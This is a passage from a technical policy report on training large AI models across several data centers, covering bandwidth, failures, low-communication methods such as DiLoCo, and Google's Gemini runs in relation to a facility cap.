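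The number of parameters hardly affects how difficult it is to link campuses. For a given cluster and batch, doubling a model's size doubles both the length of its gradient and the computing time. The ratio of total parameters to those used for each token matters much more. Epoch AI set this ratio at 18, in line with DeepSeek-V3. A model that used all of its 4 trillion parameters for every token would need the same computing time as Epoch AI's, but its gradient would take only 11 milliseconds to send. Adding more experts to a model raises the ratio and so makes linking harder.

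Link failures are the least certain part. Epoch AI allows for occasional corrupted data, which adds about a millisecond to each exchange, but not for a cut cable or a broken switch. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) points out that chips in large runs depend on each other so closely that a fault on one critical link can slow all of them. Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues (2026) say in *ScaleAcross* that ordinary internet routing can take several seconds to find a way round a failed link. They propose adding a protocol that detects failures within milliseconds, but tested their design only on an emulated network.

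An interruption of a few seconds lasts only one or two training steps, so rare ones would hardly matter over 100 days. A single cut need not stop the exchange either, because it turns the ring into a chain, and the sites can still pass the sums to one end and back. The larger danger is that the training software treats a lost connection as a failure of the whole run and restarts everything.

### Nvidia's test over 1,000 km

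Nvidia has tried synchronous training between two real sites. It first trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in a data center in Chicago. It then trained the same model on 1,536 GPUs in Chicago and 1,536 in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. A signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip.

The two sites together reached over 96 percent of the single site's throughput. Useful calculation fell from 51 to 49 percent of the chips' peak speed. A loss of that size would add about four days to a 100-day run, close to Epoch AI's estimate for a much larger network.

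Nvidia reduced the traffic between sites by exchanging gradients in three stages. First, the chips at each site added up their gradients, leaving each chip with the site's total for one slice of the gradient. Each chip then exchanged only that slice with its counterpart at the other site. Finally, the chips at each site shared the combined slices with each other. The long link carried each site's total once, instead of a separate gradient from every group of chips. Nvidia also sent the data in chunks while the chips were computing.

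The measured delay was about twice what Epoch AI's figure of 5 microseconds per kilometre would give for a 1,000 km link. Real fibre routes are rarely straight, and equipment along the way adds to the delay. If the delay on Epoch AI's ring were also twice as long, the exchange would take about 240 milliseconds instead of 220, still about 5 percent of a step. So over a few thousand kilometres, latency adds little to training time as long as the sites exchange data only once per step.

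The test provides less evidence about bandwidth. Nvidia did not publish the link's capacity or the batch size, so outsiders cannot calculate how close the exchange came to delaying the chips. Nvidia also did not say how long the run lasted or how it dealt with failures. The cluster was also tiny by current standards. Epoch AI's example has 1,200 times as many chips and 11 times as many sites, all of which have to stay in step.

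### Meta's run on 98,000 chips

Meta has published results from a far larger cluster over much shorter distances. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, trained a model with several trillion parameters on about 98,000 H100s in four nearby buildings. The buildings may well stand on one campus, so the run can't be counted as training across sites. But it divided the work in the same way, and it shows what happens when many more chips have to stay in step.

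The cluster held 12 copies of the model, each on 8,192 GPUs. Meta kept each copy inside a single building because a message between buildings took 30 times as long as one within a rack, and the links between buildings could carry only a little over a third of what the chips might send at once. The chips that shared a copy exchanged data constantly over the fast local network, using tensor and pipeline parallelism. The copies exchanged only gradients, by ring all-reduce, mostly while the chips were computing. Each step took about 20 seconds. When nothing failed, each chip ran at about 450 trillion operations per second, with or without Meta's new method for handling failures.

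Failures were the main problem. Meta estimates that with 100,000 GPUs, a failure would occur every 18 minutes. In conventional synchronous training, one broken GPU stops all the others, and restarting at this scale takes about 10 minutes. That would leave only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44 percent, for training.

Meta's method removes only the copy with the broken chip, and the other 11 keep training while software replaces the faulty machine. To catch up, the repaired copy fetches the current parameters from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero for one step. Meta calculates that this raises effective training time to 80 percent.

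The 80 percent figure is somewhat optimistic. It assumes that each failure stops the whole cluster for three minutes, but in the full-scale test the cluster stopped for about three minutes when a copy failed and for another 100 seconds when the copy returned. With those delays, the same calculation gives about 72 percent. Meta traced 90 seconds of the delay to two faults in its software and had fixes for both, but had not repeated the test on the full cluster. The printed formula has 11/18 instead of 11/12; the corrected version gives 80 percent.

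However, the 18-minute interval may be too pessimistic. Meta's earlier runs on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs per server, that rate would mean one interruption about every 50 minutes on 98,000 GPUs. Conventional training would then be effective about 80 percent of the time, so Meta's method would improve on it by less.

The paper also tested whether training with missing copies makes the model worse. It found no lasting difference when copies were removed and restored during runs of a much smaller model on 256 GPUs. Limited resources allowed only one short run at full scale.

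If a link between campuses failed, the same approach could let the software drop the affected site and continue training at the others. In Epoch AI's example, losing an average site would reduce the cluster's speed by about 4 percent. When the site returned, it could fetch the 720 terabytes it needed in about one second over a 6-petabit-per-second link, well within a single step.

Broken chips would be a much bigger problem than broken links. At Meta's estimated failure rate, a cluster of 3.7 million GPUs would have a failure about every 29 seconds, or once every six steps. Each failure in Meta's test stopped the whole cluster for minutes, so a 10 GW run using the same method and chips that fail as often would make almost no progress. Epoch AI assumes that developers will already have solved such problems inside each data center. A single 10 GW campus would need the same solutions, because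 the number of failures depends on how many chips are in the run and hardly at all on how far apart they are.

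## How much can the link between campuses be slowed?

Epoch AI's 10 GW example needs 4,800 km of new fibre carrying 6 petabits per second, because its sites exchange gradients after every training step. If sites could train one model over data centers' existing connections, a developer could link almost any campuses it owns. Most attempts to do this let copies of the model train separately for a while before synchronizing them.

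### Training apart, then averaging

The best-known method of this kind is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It is a variant of data parallelism in which one round with M sites works as follows:

1. All sites start from the same parameters, θ.
2. Site m makes H ordinary training steps without contacting the others, and ends with parameters θₘ.
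3. It computes how far its copy has moved, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The sites average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. An "outer optimiser" changes θ using Δ as if it were a gradient, and every site continues from the result.

The simplest outer optimiser would subtract Δ from θ, which gives the plain average of the sites' models. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries the model further in a direction that several rounds have agreed on:

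v_new = θ − ηΔ

θ_new = v_new + β(v_new − v_old)

Here v_old is the value of v from the round before, and common settings are η = 0.7 and β = 0.9. Suppose one parameter starts at 5.00, and after H steps it is 4.80 at one site and 4.90 at the other. The average difference is 0.15, so plain averaging would move the parameter to 4.85. If earlier rounds had also been lowering it, with v_old at 5.09, momentum would move it to 4.72. The DiLoCo paper found that using momentum gave much better models than plain averaging.

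Each difference Δₘ has as many numbers as a gradient, so one exchange involves as much data as in synchronous training. But the sites need to exchange data only once every H steps. With H = 30, the average traffic falls 30-fold.

### Sending the model in pieces

DiLoCo does not reduce peak traffic, because the link is idle for H steps and then carries the whole model at once while the chips wait. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges them at different steps. The chips keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the update a few steps late.

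Google's most recent experiments used 24 fragments and exchanged each one once every 24 steps. Every exchange had two steps to finish, so two fragments were always on the link. Google also tried sending fewer bits per number. On a model with 2 billion parameters, going from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) by only 0.09 percent, but going to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent.

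These settings would greatly reduce the link speed needed for Epoch AI's hypothetical model. One fragment of the 72-trillion-parameter model would have 3 trillion parameters, or 12 terabits at 4 bits each. If a training step takes 4.8 seconds, a link that carries about 2.5 terabits per second in each direction would be fast enough. That requires four channels of 800 gigabits per second instead of 7,500. Smaller batches would shorten the steps and require proportionally faster links, but even a tenfold increase would leave them far below 6 petabits per second.

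How much the link can be slowed depends on how much idle time the developer accepts. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated the bandwidth a 405-billion-parameter model would need for its chips to spend 95 percent of their time computing. Ordinary data parallelism needed 324 gigabits per second (Gbps). DiLoCo needed 34 Gbps with 100 steps between exchanges and 13 Gbps with 300. With 100 steps, DiLoCo would need only 2 Gbps if the chips could sit idle half the time.

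Models made of many experts are harder for DiLoCo too, because it sends every expert's parameters. *FoMoE* (Sani, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposed giving each site only some of the experts. When a token needs an expert its site lacks, the software skips that expert instead of sending data across the link. This cut communication by up to 1.42 times compared with other low-communication methods, and reduced the memory each site needs. The researchers trained only small models this way and calculated the benefits at 100 billion parameters.

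### Letting each site run at its own pace

Neither version of DiLoCo solves the problem of broken chips, which could nearly halt a synchronous 10 GW run. The sites still wait for one another at each exchange, so one slow or broken site delays the rest.

In April 2026, Google published a version that removes this wait. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divide the cluster into independent "learners", each a group of chips with its own copy of the model. A central synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors, keeps the official version of the parameters. After every step, each learner reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since its last update. When a fragment is due for an exchange, the synchroniser goes through four stages:

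- **Quorum.** It waits until a minimum number of learners have reported. Google usually set this minimum to one, so that no failed learner could block the others.
- **Grace window.** If there is time to spare, it waits a little longer so that more learners can take part.
- **Merging.** It fetches the fragment from the learners that have reported, combines their changes and applies the outer optimiser.
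- **Return.** It sends the new fragment to the learners, which overwrite their own version and keep training.

The length of the grace window depends on the slack:

slack = τ × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to exchange the fragment)

where τ is the number of steps allowed for the exchange. With τ = 2, steps of 5 seconds, 1 second to reach the quorum and 3 seconds for the exchange, there are 6 seconds of slack. The synchroniser can use most of that without making any learner wait.

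Learners that have done more work get more weight in the merger:

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

Suppose learner A has taken two steps of 10 million tokens each, and learner B has taken one. A's weight is twice B's. Learner C has lost half its chips and has taken two steps of 5 million tokens each. It has processed as many tokens as B, but gets half B's weight because its gradients came from smaller, noisier batches. A learner that has failed completely has a weight of zero until it returns and copies the current state from a healthy learner.

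Google tested the grace window with eight learners on two generations of its TPU chips. The slowest learners trailed the fastest by 18 percent even before the researchers added random delays. Waiting for all eight left the chips productive 84 percent of the time. With a quorum of one and no grace window, the chips were never idle, but the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace window raised the score to 37.0, still with no idle time.

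### What Google tested, and at what scale

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the method, reports that training across eight data centers needs 0.84 Gbps of bandwidth in simulations, compared with 198 Gbps for ordinary data parallelism. Exchanging each fragment only every 24 steps cuts the bandwidth 24-fold. Sending 4 bits instead of 16 and spreading each exchange over two steps could explain most of the remaining reduction.

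Google also trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. Douillard says this was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation, which is plausible for such slow links. At 16 bits per parameter, the model's gradient is 192 gigabits, so a conventional run would wait roughly 40 to 100 seconds after each step. The advantage would nearly disappear on a fast link, since Nvidia's synchronous run between Chicago and Virginia lost only about 4 percent of its speed. Google's run therefore shows that ordinary connections are enough for a model of this size. Douillard gives no test scores for the model.

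Google did compare test scores in other runs with its Gemma 4 models, which averaged 64.1 percent with Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4 percent with conventional training. For a model with 5 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, the averages stayed within 0.3 points of an undisturbed conventional run even under heavy simulated failures. Individual results varied more. After fine-tuning, this model scored 18.6 instead of 21.4 percent on a test of knowledge, but 35.4 instead of 23.8 percent on school mathematics. Such large swings in both directions suggest that the tests are too noisy to detect a small loss of quality.

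The results on hardware failures come from a simulator. Google assumed that each chip fails once a year, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. It then calculated goodput, the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training steps.

| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 300,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group that stops at every failure | 72% | 57% | 27% | 18% |
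| One group that can continue without failed parts | 88% | 80% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 learners | 94% | 88% | 70% | 54% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 96% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 98% | 93% | 86% |

The announcement compares 88 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo with 27 percent for conventional training at 1.2 million chips. It would be fairer to compare the 88 percent with the 58 percent in the second row, because software like Meta's can already continue training with fewer chips.

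The failure rate assumed in Google's simulation also favours the new method. Meta's estimate works out to one failure per GPU every 3.4 years. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 350,000 do in the simulation, and the gap between eight learners and one adaptable group would be about 16 percentage points instead of 30.

Google's experiments used only about a thousand real chips to simulate a cluster of a million. When a simulated chip failed, the software shrank the real batch by the proportion that the larger cluster would have lost. This is a reasonable test of whether failures damage the model, but it cannot show whether the synchroniser, the network and the recovery software would work with a thousand times as many chips. For example, a simulator would not have included the two software faults that Meta had on 98,000 GPUs.

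If the simulation is right, the method would remove the biggest obstacle to Epoch AI's 10 GW run. In the table, eight learners with 1.2 million chips in total do as well as one adaptable group with 150,000, and Google says that goodput generally depends on the number of chips per learner. With 3.7 million chips at 23 sites, each site would have about 160,000, so goodput would be around 88 percent even at Google's high failure rate. This requires a learner to reorganise itself within tens of seconds, whereas Meta's cluster took minutes. But several learners can also run on one campus, so the method makes a single 10 GW site more practical too.

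Only linked sites let a developer train on spare chips elsewhere. Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model with four permanent learners and added more for part of the run, as a developer might do at night when fewer customers use its models. With Decoupled DiLoCo, doubling the number of learners during those periods cut the training time by 25 percent. Conventional training was no faster with the extra learners, because transferring the model to the new chips and exchanging gradients with them used up the time saved. A developer could therefore add chips installed for other work to a training run for a few hours at a time.

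### Larger models and more sites

Whether these methods suit the largest models depends on how much they reduce quality as models grow. Charles and colleagues trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, using one to eight copies and 30 steps between exchanges. They measured how well the models learned, but calculated the network times rather than training over slow links. The table shows how much higher or lower the final loss was than with ordinary data parallelism.

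| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

More copies make the result worse, and larger models suffer less. From the smaller runs, Charles and colleagues fitted formulas for predicting the loss of larger models. For ordinary training they found

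L = 18.1 × N^(−0.0953)

where L is the loss and N the number of parameters. Their formula for four copies falls slightly faster and crosses this one at about 4 billion parameters, so DiLoCo should be ahead at 10 billion. With two copies it was. With four it was still 0.29 percent behind, a wider gap than the 0.18 percent at 4 billion. The researchers had not tuned the settings of these largest runs as thoroughly, which may be the reason, but so far the improvement with size has been weaker than the formulas predict.

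The first formula also converts these percentages into computing. Charles and colleagues increased the training data in proportion to the model, so the computing for a run grows with N². A loss 0.29 percent higher is what an ordinary run would reach with about 6 percent less computing. A loss 1.1 percent higher, as with eight copies at 2.4 billion parameters, is what it would reach with about 20 percent less. Synchronous training on Epoch AI's fast ring would add 4 or 5 percent to the training time. With four copies, the slow link is therefore about as inefficient as the fast one, and a developer that can lay the fibre has little to gain from DiLoCo's low traffic. With eight copies, the fast link would probably be the better choice, unless the gap in loss keeps shrinking in much larger models.

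The comparison with ordinary training also makes DiLoCo look slightly better than it should, because a developer with one campus can use the outer optimiser too. Charles and colleagues found that the outer optimiser improved training even with a single copy of the model. At 2.4 billion parameters, one copy trained this way had a loss 0.4 percent below that of ordinary training, while two copies had a loss 0.1 percent below.

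DiLoCo does have an advantage in batch size, the most uncertain assumption in Epoch AI's example. Charles and colleagues found that ordinary training got worse quickly as batches grew, while DiLoCo's results stayed much more stable. In their fitted formula, doubling the number of model copies raises the best total batch size by about 27 percent, which leaves more time for each exchange.

Google's tests of Decoupled DiLoCo extend these results to 16 learners. In a 2-billion-parameter model, quality didn't drop with up to eight learners, but at 16 the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 33.6. One cause seems to be that the learners' changes point in almost unrelated directions. Averaging 16 such changes of equal length gives a change only a quarter as long, so the model moves too little in each round. Google therefore averages the lengths and directions separately, which raised the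 image score with 16 learners from 28.2 to 33.6. Longer training also helped the 2-billion-parameter model, which with eight learners was slightly behind conventional training at 26 billion tokens but slightly ahead at 1.3 trillion.

Beyond 16 copies the evidence is less encouraging. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tested up to 128 copies of small models with 178 and 512 million parameters. All the low-communication methods fell further behind ordinary training as the number of copies grew. IsoLoCo, an improved method, did better than DiLoCo throughout, but at 128 copies its loss was still 9.7 percent higher than that of ordinary training. If Charles and colleagues' formula applied here, an ordinary run could reach the same loss with about a seventh of the computing. With that much extra computing needed, spreading a run over a hundred small sites would be pointless,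 at least for models of this size. Epoch AI's 23 sites are much closer to the range where DiLoCo works well. A developer could also join neighbouring sites by fast links and run one copy on each group, so that 23 sites would need only four or five copies.

Researchers disagree about how rarely large models can synchronise. Charles and colleagues tested intervals of up to 300 training steps and found that longer intervals did less harm to larger models. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), an interval of 1,000 steps hardly affected a model with 160 million parameters but made models with 600 million and 1.5 billion noticeably worse. The smallest model had trained on different text from the 600-million-parameter model, so size may not be the cause. The two findings could both be right if large models tolerate 300 steps but not 1,000. Synchronising every 24 steps already cuts the traffic in Epoch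 AI's example to a few terabits per second, so a developer with reasonably good links would not need such long intervals.

### A run across three supercomputers

In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) used DiLoCo to train a model with 600 million parameters on Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in the United States. The group was outside the large AI companies and did not control the machines. The sites are up to 7,400 km apart and use chips from two manufacturers.

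The result was clearly worse than ordinary, centralised training on one machine. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The three-site run reached 34.7 and the centralised run 28.2. A run on LUMI and Snellius alone reached only 37.5 and took almost 20 hours, while the centralised run took less than 6.

Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two-site run's loss was about 8.5 percent higher than the centralised run's. Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 0.2 percent with two copies of a model of similar size. Different settings probably explain most of the difference between these results. Charles and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and batch size for each method and exchanged updates every 30 steps. Palanciyan and colleagues exchanged updates every 100 steps and kept the number of steps and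 the combined batch size the same as in the centralised run. A higher learning rate improved their centralised run's perplexity from 28.2 to 24.5, so their settings were far from the best even for ordinary training.

The three-site figure is also hard to interpret because part of the run was single-site training. LUMI and Frontier trained together and then dropped out, leaving Snellius to continue alone. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that distance itself makes a model worse.

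It is better evidence of the practical difficulties. Each exchange, including the time to save the model, took about 110 seconds, although the model was only 1.3 gigabytes. Google's links of 2 to 5 Gbps could have sent it in a few seconds. In a test of different intervals, these pauses took up 32 percent of the time with 100 steps between exchanges and 3.1 percent with 2,000, but an interval that long risks damaging the model. When the sites had equal work, the faster one finished early and stood idle for 75 percent of the phase. Dividing the work according to speed cut this to 8 percent.

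The software that distributed the data worked well. A coordinator assigned each site small blocks of text and took them back if the site stopped responding. Sites left the run four times, but no block was lost or used twice. Palanciyan and colleagues describe training across sites as "operational rather than competitive", meaning that it lets researchers use computing time they could not otherwise combine. A company that owns all its sites and the network between them would avoid many of these problems.

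### Reinforcement learning needs much less traffic

DiLoCo is for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then usually improve the model through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to many problems, a program or a person scores them, and the training software adjusts its parameters to make good answers more likely. The updated model then writes the next set of answers.

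The rollout, in which the model writes its answers, is easy to move to another site. The chips there need only the current parameters and the problems, and they send back only text. They do not compute gradients, and the groups of chips that each hold a copy of the model can work at different speeds. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that the Chinese company ByteDance uses in production, reports that new parameters typically go out every few minutes to tens of minutes. Synchronous pretraining, by contrast, requires an exchange every few seconds.

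For a model with 72 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, an update every ten minutes would need a link of about 2 terabits per second to each site. DiLoCo needs a similar bandwidth, but it averages separately trained copies of the model, which can reduce quality.

The chips at the remote site still have to wait while new parameters arrive, because they cannot write answers with a partly updated model. Ye and colleagues measured this wait with a 9-billion-parameter model. Sixteen GPUs in one data center trained the model, and eight in another ran four copies of it to write answers. Each machine had a 200 Gbps network connection.

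With ByteDance's older software, all four copies fetched the parameters across the link at the same time, and each GPU waited 7.8 seconds in a training step of 68 seconds. TensorHub sends the parameters across only once. The first copy waited 2.5 seconds, the others got the parameters from it over the local network in 0.45 seconds, and the whole step took 60 seconds. Storing the incoming parameters in ordinary memory first, while the GPUs kept working, cut the first copy's wait to 0.21 seconds.

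This test used 24 GPUs, so it shows that the wait can be short but not how the system behaves between two large campuses. TensorHub has run on 1,024 GPUs with a simulated trillion-parameter model, but only within one data center.

Generating synthetic data, text that a model writes for later training, needs even less communication. The remote site needs a new copy of the model only when the developer changes it, and the text takes up little space. At 4 bytes per token, all 2,000 trillion tokens in Epoch AI's example would come to 8 petabytes, which a connection of less than 8 Gbps could carry in 100 days.

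According to Ye and colleagues, rollouts can take more than 90 percent of the time in reinforcement learning. Most of that stage could therefore run at sites much smaller than the one that updates the parameters. How much time this saves overall depends on how long pretraining takes. Suppose a developer with one site spends half its training time on reinforcement learning, and 90 percent of that on rollouts. Even unlimited capacity for rollouts elsewhere could then shorten the total by at most 45 percent. If reinforcement learning took a tenth of the time, the saving would be at most 9 percent. The speed of pretraining would still depend on the main site unless the developer ran that stage across linked sites as well.

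## What has Google shown by training Gemini in several data centers?

Google has reported training three versions of Gemini, its main family of AI models, each in several data centers: Gemini 1.0 in 2023, 1.5 in 2024 and 2.5 in 2025. It trained at least Gemini 1.0 and 2.5 synchronously, with the data centers exchanging gradients after every step. But Google has not published the data centers' locations, and some or all may have been neighbouring buildings.

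### Gemini 1.0 and the pod

In its technical report on the first generation, *Gemini* (2023), Google describes training the largest version, Ultra, on a "large fleet" of its TPUv4 chips "across multiple datacenters". Google installs these chips in pods, each with its own high-speed network. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a TPUv4 pod has 4,096 chips, arranged in 64 cubes of 64 chips, with each cube in one rack. Optical switches join the cubes by steering beams of light with tiny mirrors. Google kept a few cubes in each pod as spares during the Ultra run, and the switches can rearrange a pod's connections in about ten seconds.

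The boundary between pods is a natural place to split a training run across buildings. Google trained one copy of Ultra in each pod and used data parallelism between pods. Its software scheduled the data exchanges in advance so that they overlapped with computation as much as possible.

Having several copies of the model also reduced the time lost to failures. When a machine broke, Google restored the lost data from an intact copy in another machine's memory instead of reading a saved version from disk. Google credits this with raising goodput, the share of time spent on useful training, from 85 to 97 percent on its largest training job, even though Ultra used far more chips than earlier models.

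A week after the launch, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that Google had trained Ultra across "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". He would not say how many sites. He said that spreading the run gave Google the space and power for a larger cluster, and protected it against power problems at any one location. Because Kurian distinguished sites from the clusters within them, his remark is the best evidence that a Gemini run extended beyond one campus. But he did not define "site", and the technical report refers only to data centers.

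### Gemini 2.5 and Pathways

Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 also describes training on several TPUv4 pods in multiple data centers. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports synchronous training on several pods, each with 8,960 of the newer TPUv5p chips, "distributed across multiple datacenters". Hardware failures interrupted this run several times an hour.

Google coordinated the Gemini 1.0 and 2.5 runs with software called Pathways. In many training systems, every machine runs its own copy of the training program, and the copies have to stay synchronized. With Pathways, a single program called the controller directs all the chips and monitors the whole run. Google says this design made two kinds of failure easier to handle.

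The first is a broken chip or machine. The software treats each pod as one or more slices, which are groups of cubes that work together. When part of a slice fails, the system drops that slice, reorganises the run in tens of seconds, and continues with the other slices at about 97 percent of full speed. Without this feature, the whole run would have waited ten minutes or more for healthy machines.

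The second is a chip that produces wrong numbers without reporting an error. Data parallelism averages gradients, so one wrong gradient affects every copy of the model, including those in other data centers. When a step looks suspicious, Google's system immediately repeats it and compares the results from each device. Google repeated about 0.25 percent of the steps, and 6 percent of those repeats, or about one step in 6,700 overall, revealed real hardware errors. In earlier large runs, finding the faulty machine could take many hours.

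The chips spent 93.4 percent of the run computing. About half of the remaining time went on reorganising the run after failures, and the other half on rare cases in which automatic recovery did not work. Reorganising took about two minutes of every hour, enough for four failures at 30 seconds each. If each had taken ten minutes instead, Google would have lost up to 40 minutes of every hour.

Jouppi and colleagues give the goodput of this run as 93 percent and compare it with 97 percent for Gemini 1.0, which they describe as a smaller run. The two figures are not quite comparable. In the 1.0 report, Google counts only time spent on "useful new steps", but about 4.5 percent of the steps in the 2.5 run were repeats, or steps that engineers discarded while correcting problems with the model. Without them, goodput was

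0.934 × (1 − 0.045) = 0.89

or 89 percent.

The 93.4 percent figure shows little about how much the distance between data centers slowed training. Google attributes all the time not spent computing to failures and lists no time lost to the network. Perhaps the data exchanges overlapped so well with computing that the chips hardly waited. But Google may also have counted short waits within a step as computing time. If so, the links could have slowed the run without lowering the figure.

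### Was the run too large for one campus?

Google did not publish the number of chips in the Gemini 2.5 run. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores AI developers on openness, gives the company zero for disclosing the computing used in its final training run. But the failure figures allow a rough estimate of the chip count.

If losing one slice slowed the run by 3 percent, there were about 33 slices. Jouppi and colleagues say slices of about 2,000 chips are popular on Google's newer Ironwood pods. If the Gemini run used slices of that size, it had about 68,000 chips. That many TPUv5p chips have about the same peak speed with 16-bit numbers as 31,000 H100s. Google's Papillion campus alone had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, according to Epoch AI's list of record sites.

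A slice cannot be larger than a pod, so the estimate also has an upper limit of 33 full pods, equivalent to about 137,000 H100s. That is more than Papillion had in 2024, but less than the 200,000 at Colossus 1 in February 2025. The estimate assumes that the missing slice caused all of the lost speed, and it would change noticeably if the rounded 3 percent were slightly different. Still, it suggests that Google did not need several campuses to get enough chips for this run, and that the largest site of early 2025 could probably have handled it. Google may have split the run because other work was already using part of each campus.

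### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google has disclosed less about Gemini 3. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) names the hardware (TPUs) and software (Pathways and the programming library JAX), but gives no location, number of sites or number of chips.

The mention of Pathways does not show that a run spanned several data centers, because Google also uses it for much smaller runs. *Gemma* (2024), a report on a family of small open models, describes training one model on 16 pods and another on two. The pods had only 256 chips each and combined their results over the data-center network, using the Pathways approach. A run on several pods can therefore take place in a single data center.

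It is unclear whether Google trained Gemini 4 at one site or several. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the first Gemini 4 model on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has about a page on model training and far more on misuse and loss of control. So Gemini 4 is not yet evidence for or against training across campuses, although it would be more relevant to a cap drafted now than a 2025 training run would be.

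### What "multiple datacenters" can mean

Google's phrase could refer to neighbouring buildings on one property, several campuses around one city, or places in different parts of the country. Epoch AI interprets it in the first sense for the Gemini 2.5 run, which it describes as split across "multiple, nearby datacenter buildings". Kurian's remark about Gemini 1.0 suggests separate campuses, but doesn't indicate how far apart they were.

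The layout of Google's campuses suggests how far apart linked sites might be. In the SemiAnalysis article *Multi-Datacenter Training*, Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024) identified two regions where Google had large AI data centers close together. One is on the border between Iowa and Nebraska, where Google was upgrading its sites with fast fibre connections, and the other is around Columbus, Ohio. The table uses the article's distances for the first region, a straight-line estimate of the distance between the two regions, and Epoch AI's figure of 5 microseconds per kilometre for signals in fibre.

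| Possible meaning | Example | Distance | One-way signal time | Sites under a one-property rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring buildings | Two buildings on one campus | about 1 km | 0.005 ms | 1 |
| Campuses around one city | Council Bluffs, Omaha and Papillion | about 24 km | 0.12 ms | 3 |
| Campuses in one region | The same three and Lincoln | up to about 80 km | 0.4 ms | 4 |
| Distant regions | Nebraska and Ohio | about 1,100 km | 5.5 ms | 2 or more |

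Patel and colleagues stated that Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra in several data centers, but did not connect the run to any of these places. They also predicted that Google would be able to do gigawatt-scale training runs across several campuses in 2025, and suggested that it could later join the two regions. Neither the prediction nor the suggestion is evidence that Google trained a particular model this way.

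Google's use of synchronous training does little to narrow down how far apart its data centers were. Nvidia's test between Chicago and Virginia, about the same distance as Nebraska to Ohio, lost only about 4 percent of its speed. The bandwidth between Google's data centers would be more informative, because a fast link over 1,000 km costs much more than one between neighbouring buildings, but Google did not publish it for Gemini 1.0 or 2.5.

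Property boundaries matter more than distance for a facility cap. If Epoch AI is right about Gemini 2.5 and the buildings were on one campus, a cap on that site would have covered the whole run. If Google instead used Council Bluffs and Papillion, each campus could have stayed below a cap that the whole run exceeded, and Google would not have needed a cross-country network to train a model larger than the cap was meant to allow. The two campuses are less than an hour's drive apart, but they are separate sites under both a one-property rule and Epoch AI's 10-kilometre rule of thumb.

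### Virgo Network and the million-chip cluster

On 22 April 2026, Google announced a training chip called TPU 8t and Virgo, a network for connecting the chips. According to *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026), Google can connect 134,000 of these chips in a single data center, and more than a million in one training cluster "across multiple data center sites". For Nvidia's coming Rubin chips, the stated limits are 80,000 in one data center and 960,000 across several sites.

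A million-chip cluster would use more than one kind of network. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026), in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric*, describe three layers:

1. Direct links connect the chips within a pod, which now holds up to 9,600 of them.
2. Virgo connects about 14 pods into one fabric, a network in which any chip can exchange data with any other at high speed. It can carry up to 47 petabits per second between one half of the chips and the other.
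3. Jupiter, Google's existing general-purpose network, connects the chips to storage and carries traffic between sites during very large training runs.

One Virgo fabric is therefore limited to 134,000 chips, and a million chips would need at least eight fabrics with slower connections between them. Google's announcements do not include the bandwidth of those connections. The 47 petabits per second applies only within a fabric, so it cannot be compared directly with the 6 petabits per second that Epoch AI assumed between distant sites.

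In the same article, Siman-Tov and Singh write that training demands "now exceed the power and space of a single data center". This is direct evidence that one site is no longer enough only if "data center" means a whole site. They describe Virgo's design as treating the campus as a computer. A month later, Koley and Singh (2026) wrote in *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* that Virgo can extend over several data centers and so remove "physical building limitations", which suggests that a data center is roughly one building. A training run can outgrow a building without outgrowing its campus, and the developer may then add buildings to the campus.

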